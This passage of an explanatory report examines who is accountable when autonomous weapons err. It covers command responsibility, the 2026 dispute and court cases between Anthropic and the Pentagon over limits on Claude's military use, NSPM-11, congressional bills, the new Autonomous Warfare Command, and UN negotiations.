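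Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The criticism is partly justified on accountability, because the directive specifies in detail who must approve a weapon but requires little more of its users than "appropriate care" and obedience to the law.

### Command responsibility and its gap

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. To convict, a court must find that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

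The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make mistakes, the commander could not predict its choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Human Rights Watch made a similar legal argument in 2015, saying that a machine cannot intend a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

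The usual reply is that a commander can be responsible even if no subordinate is guilty. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon is directly responsible for that decision, just as one who orders an artillery barrage is. Robert Work and Lord Houghton both take roughly this view. It works well when the launch was reckless but less well otherwise, such as if the weapon in the truck example destroys a load of drilling pipe and kills the driver.

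| What happened before the launch | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The officer knew that the weapon often mistook ordinary trucks for launchers, and that the road was busy | The officer, for an indiscriminate attack |
| Superiors knew this but did not tell the officer | The superiors |
| Tests in similar areas had shown very few errors | Perhaps nobody under criminal law |
| A software update changed the target library after the tests | Unclear: the supplier, the officials who accepted the update, or both |

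In the last two cases the officer may have done nothing wrong. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 directive listed many possible causes of failure, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking. Different people are responsible depending on the cause, and investigators may not be able to identify the cause if the weapon destroyed itself on impact.

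Human crews also make deadly mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because it found they had not known the building was a hospital. A state is still responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Autonomous weapons would therefore mostly widen an existing gap in personal blame.

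The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Hawley's view, the army board that recommended a reprimand after a Patriot killed Lieutenant White in 2003 came close to this. If a general chooses the target library and the search area, and a lieutenant only launches the weapon, the general should bear most of the responsibility. A rule that "the commander remains responsible" is fair only if it identifies the person who set the limits and that person had seen the test results.

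### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

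On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a memorandum ordering his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

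Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

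Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

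### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
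| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification was Michael's four-page memorandum, which warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

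The appeals court majority found the government's concerns sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the vendor could together justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All large models are unpredictable to some degree, so this argument depends mostly on the distrust. The courts disagree partly about how far judges should question a defense secretary's reasons for distrusting a company.

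Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it can't forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on anything else.

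### May a supplier limit what commanders can order?

The lawsuits are about what else, besides switching suppliers, the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, so neither ruling settles this question. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The government's case is mainly about democratic authority. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces through officials and officers, but they don't elect the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects that a vendor that reserves control over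 lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what they can do.

The most serious evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, even this arrangement would put someone at the company, outside the chain of command, in the approval sequence. A five-minute call would take a third of the 15 minutes available for the truck, and a ship under missile attack could not make the call.

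Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said it had never objected to a particular operation. On weapons, it argued that a supplier knows where its product fails, as an aircraft manufacturer knows how fast a plane can fly before its wings break. Commanders might ignore such a limit in an emergency, but they would want the manufacturer to state it. This argument supports the limit on autonomous warfare only until the models become reliable enough. It provides little support for the limit on surveillance, which rests on a view of what the law ought to forbid. Anthropic also made a moral argument that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

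"Veto" is too strong for a limit that a supplier announces before the sale, if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. The word would fit better if one company's model were much better than its rivals', or if forces depended on it so heavily that replacing it would take months.

"Any lawful use" also leaves much to the Pentagon's judgement. No US law bans autonomous weapons in general, and the department writes the directive that governs them. Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits the department could not change by itself. People who worry about a president misusing the armed forces may welcome such a limit, although a company could drop it for commercial reasons as easily as the Pentagon could rewrite its directive.

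### The chain of command in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned much of the government's position into official policy in NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year. They must also buy advanced models from several suppliers, which would make it harder for any one supplier to insist on its own terms.

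The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. The duties this sentence covers, such as preventing unlawful surveillance and ideological bias, mostly concern civil liberties. It does not set out who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, though the memorandum's stress on an unbroken chain of command implies that somebody in that chain should.

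In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen argues that the memorandum settles who controls a system after delivery but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He thinks Congress should set those limits. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from Joe Biden's policy. He approves of making people in the chain of command answerable but doubts that the administration will accept the checks needed to make that accountability real.

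The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security called for tighter definitions, and no new version was public by early December. The 2023 directive therefore still appears to be in force. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be public.

### What Congress might write into law

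The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn much of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not then change alone. It keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Liang reports, tries to spell out what this means. Autonomous weapons would need:

- a way for human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
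- enough monitoring data for the people controlling them
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The last requirement would help investigators find out why a weapon had destroyed the drilling truck, if the record survived the explosion. The bill would also create a central database of failures and near misses. Realistic testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

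The supervision requirement could mean only that a weapon must have equipment that lets an operator supervise it, in which case a drone with a radio would comply even after a jammer cut its link. It could also mean that the operator must be able to stop every attack, which would rule out drones designed to fight without a link, and perhaps the final approach of the semi-autonomous drones that Ukraine uses every day. The committee probably did not intend this stricter reading, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

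| Proposal | Approach to autonomous weapons and military AI |
|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Puts detailed requirements and the existing senior review into law |
| House committee text | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues |
| Bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam | Supplied substantial parts of the Senate text; more specific on domestic surveillance |
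| Bill by Senator Adam Schiff | A separate proposal, also more specific on domestic surveillance |

The Senate text drew mainly on the bill by Senators Coons and Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Its weaker protection against domestic surveillance matters for the Anthropic dispute, because surveillance was one of the company's two limits. The House text would leave the Pentagon much freer to decide both issues.

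It is unclear how much of the Senate's wording on autonomous weapons remained in the negotiated December text, which both chambers still had to pass.

### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the army, navy and other services recruit, train and equip the forces. Hegseth wants the new command to do some of both, with "service-like authorities" and a role in buying equipment as well as using it (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also said its methods would move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

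A memorandum of 30 November, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the memorandum suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

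Neither the announcement nor the memorandum, as Vincent describes them, mentions engagement authority. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. In June, the Senate committee proposed a similar command that would use forces in operations only "through other combatant commands". Under that arrangement, an admiral in the Pacific or a general in the Middle East would still order the attacks.

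The new command could still gain considerable influence over them. If it bought the software for most US drones and wrote the doctrine for using them, its staff could decide which objects the drones recognise as targets and what the drones do when they lose their communications links. Regional commanders would then choose from settings designed at the new headquarters. This is an inference from the command's planned powers, and its influence will depend heavily on whether regional commanders can change the target libraries themselves.

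### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its members agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including one that people must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any member can block a stronger text.

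A group of government experts has since worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate others, for example by limiting their targets, area and duration. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American standard with campaigners' preferred word, "control". Like Directive 3000.09, this wording leaves open how much judgement a particular attack needs, and it does not specify the rank of the person exercising it.

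The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and there is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though most governments want one. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution meant to speed up the work, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The United States had earlier promoted a voluntary declaration that armed forces should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

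States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.
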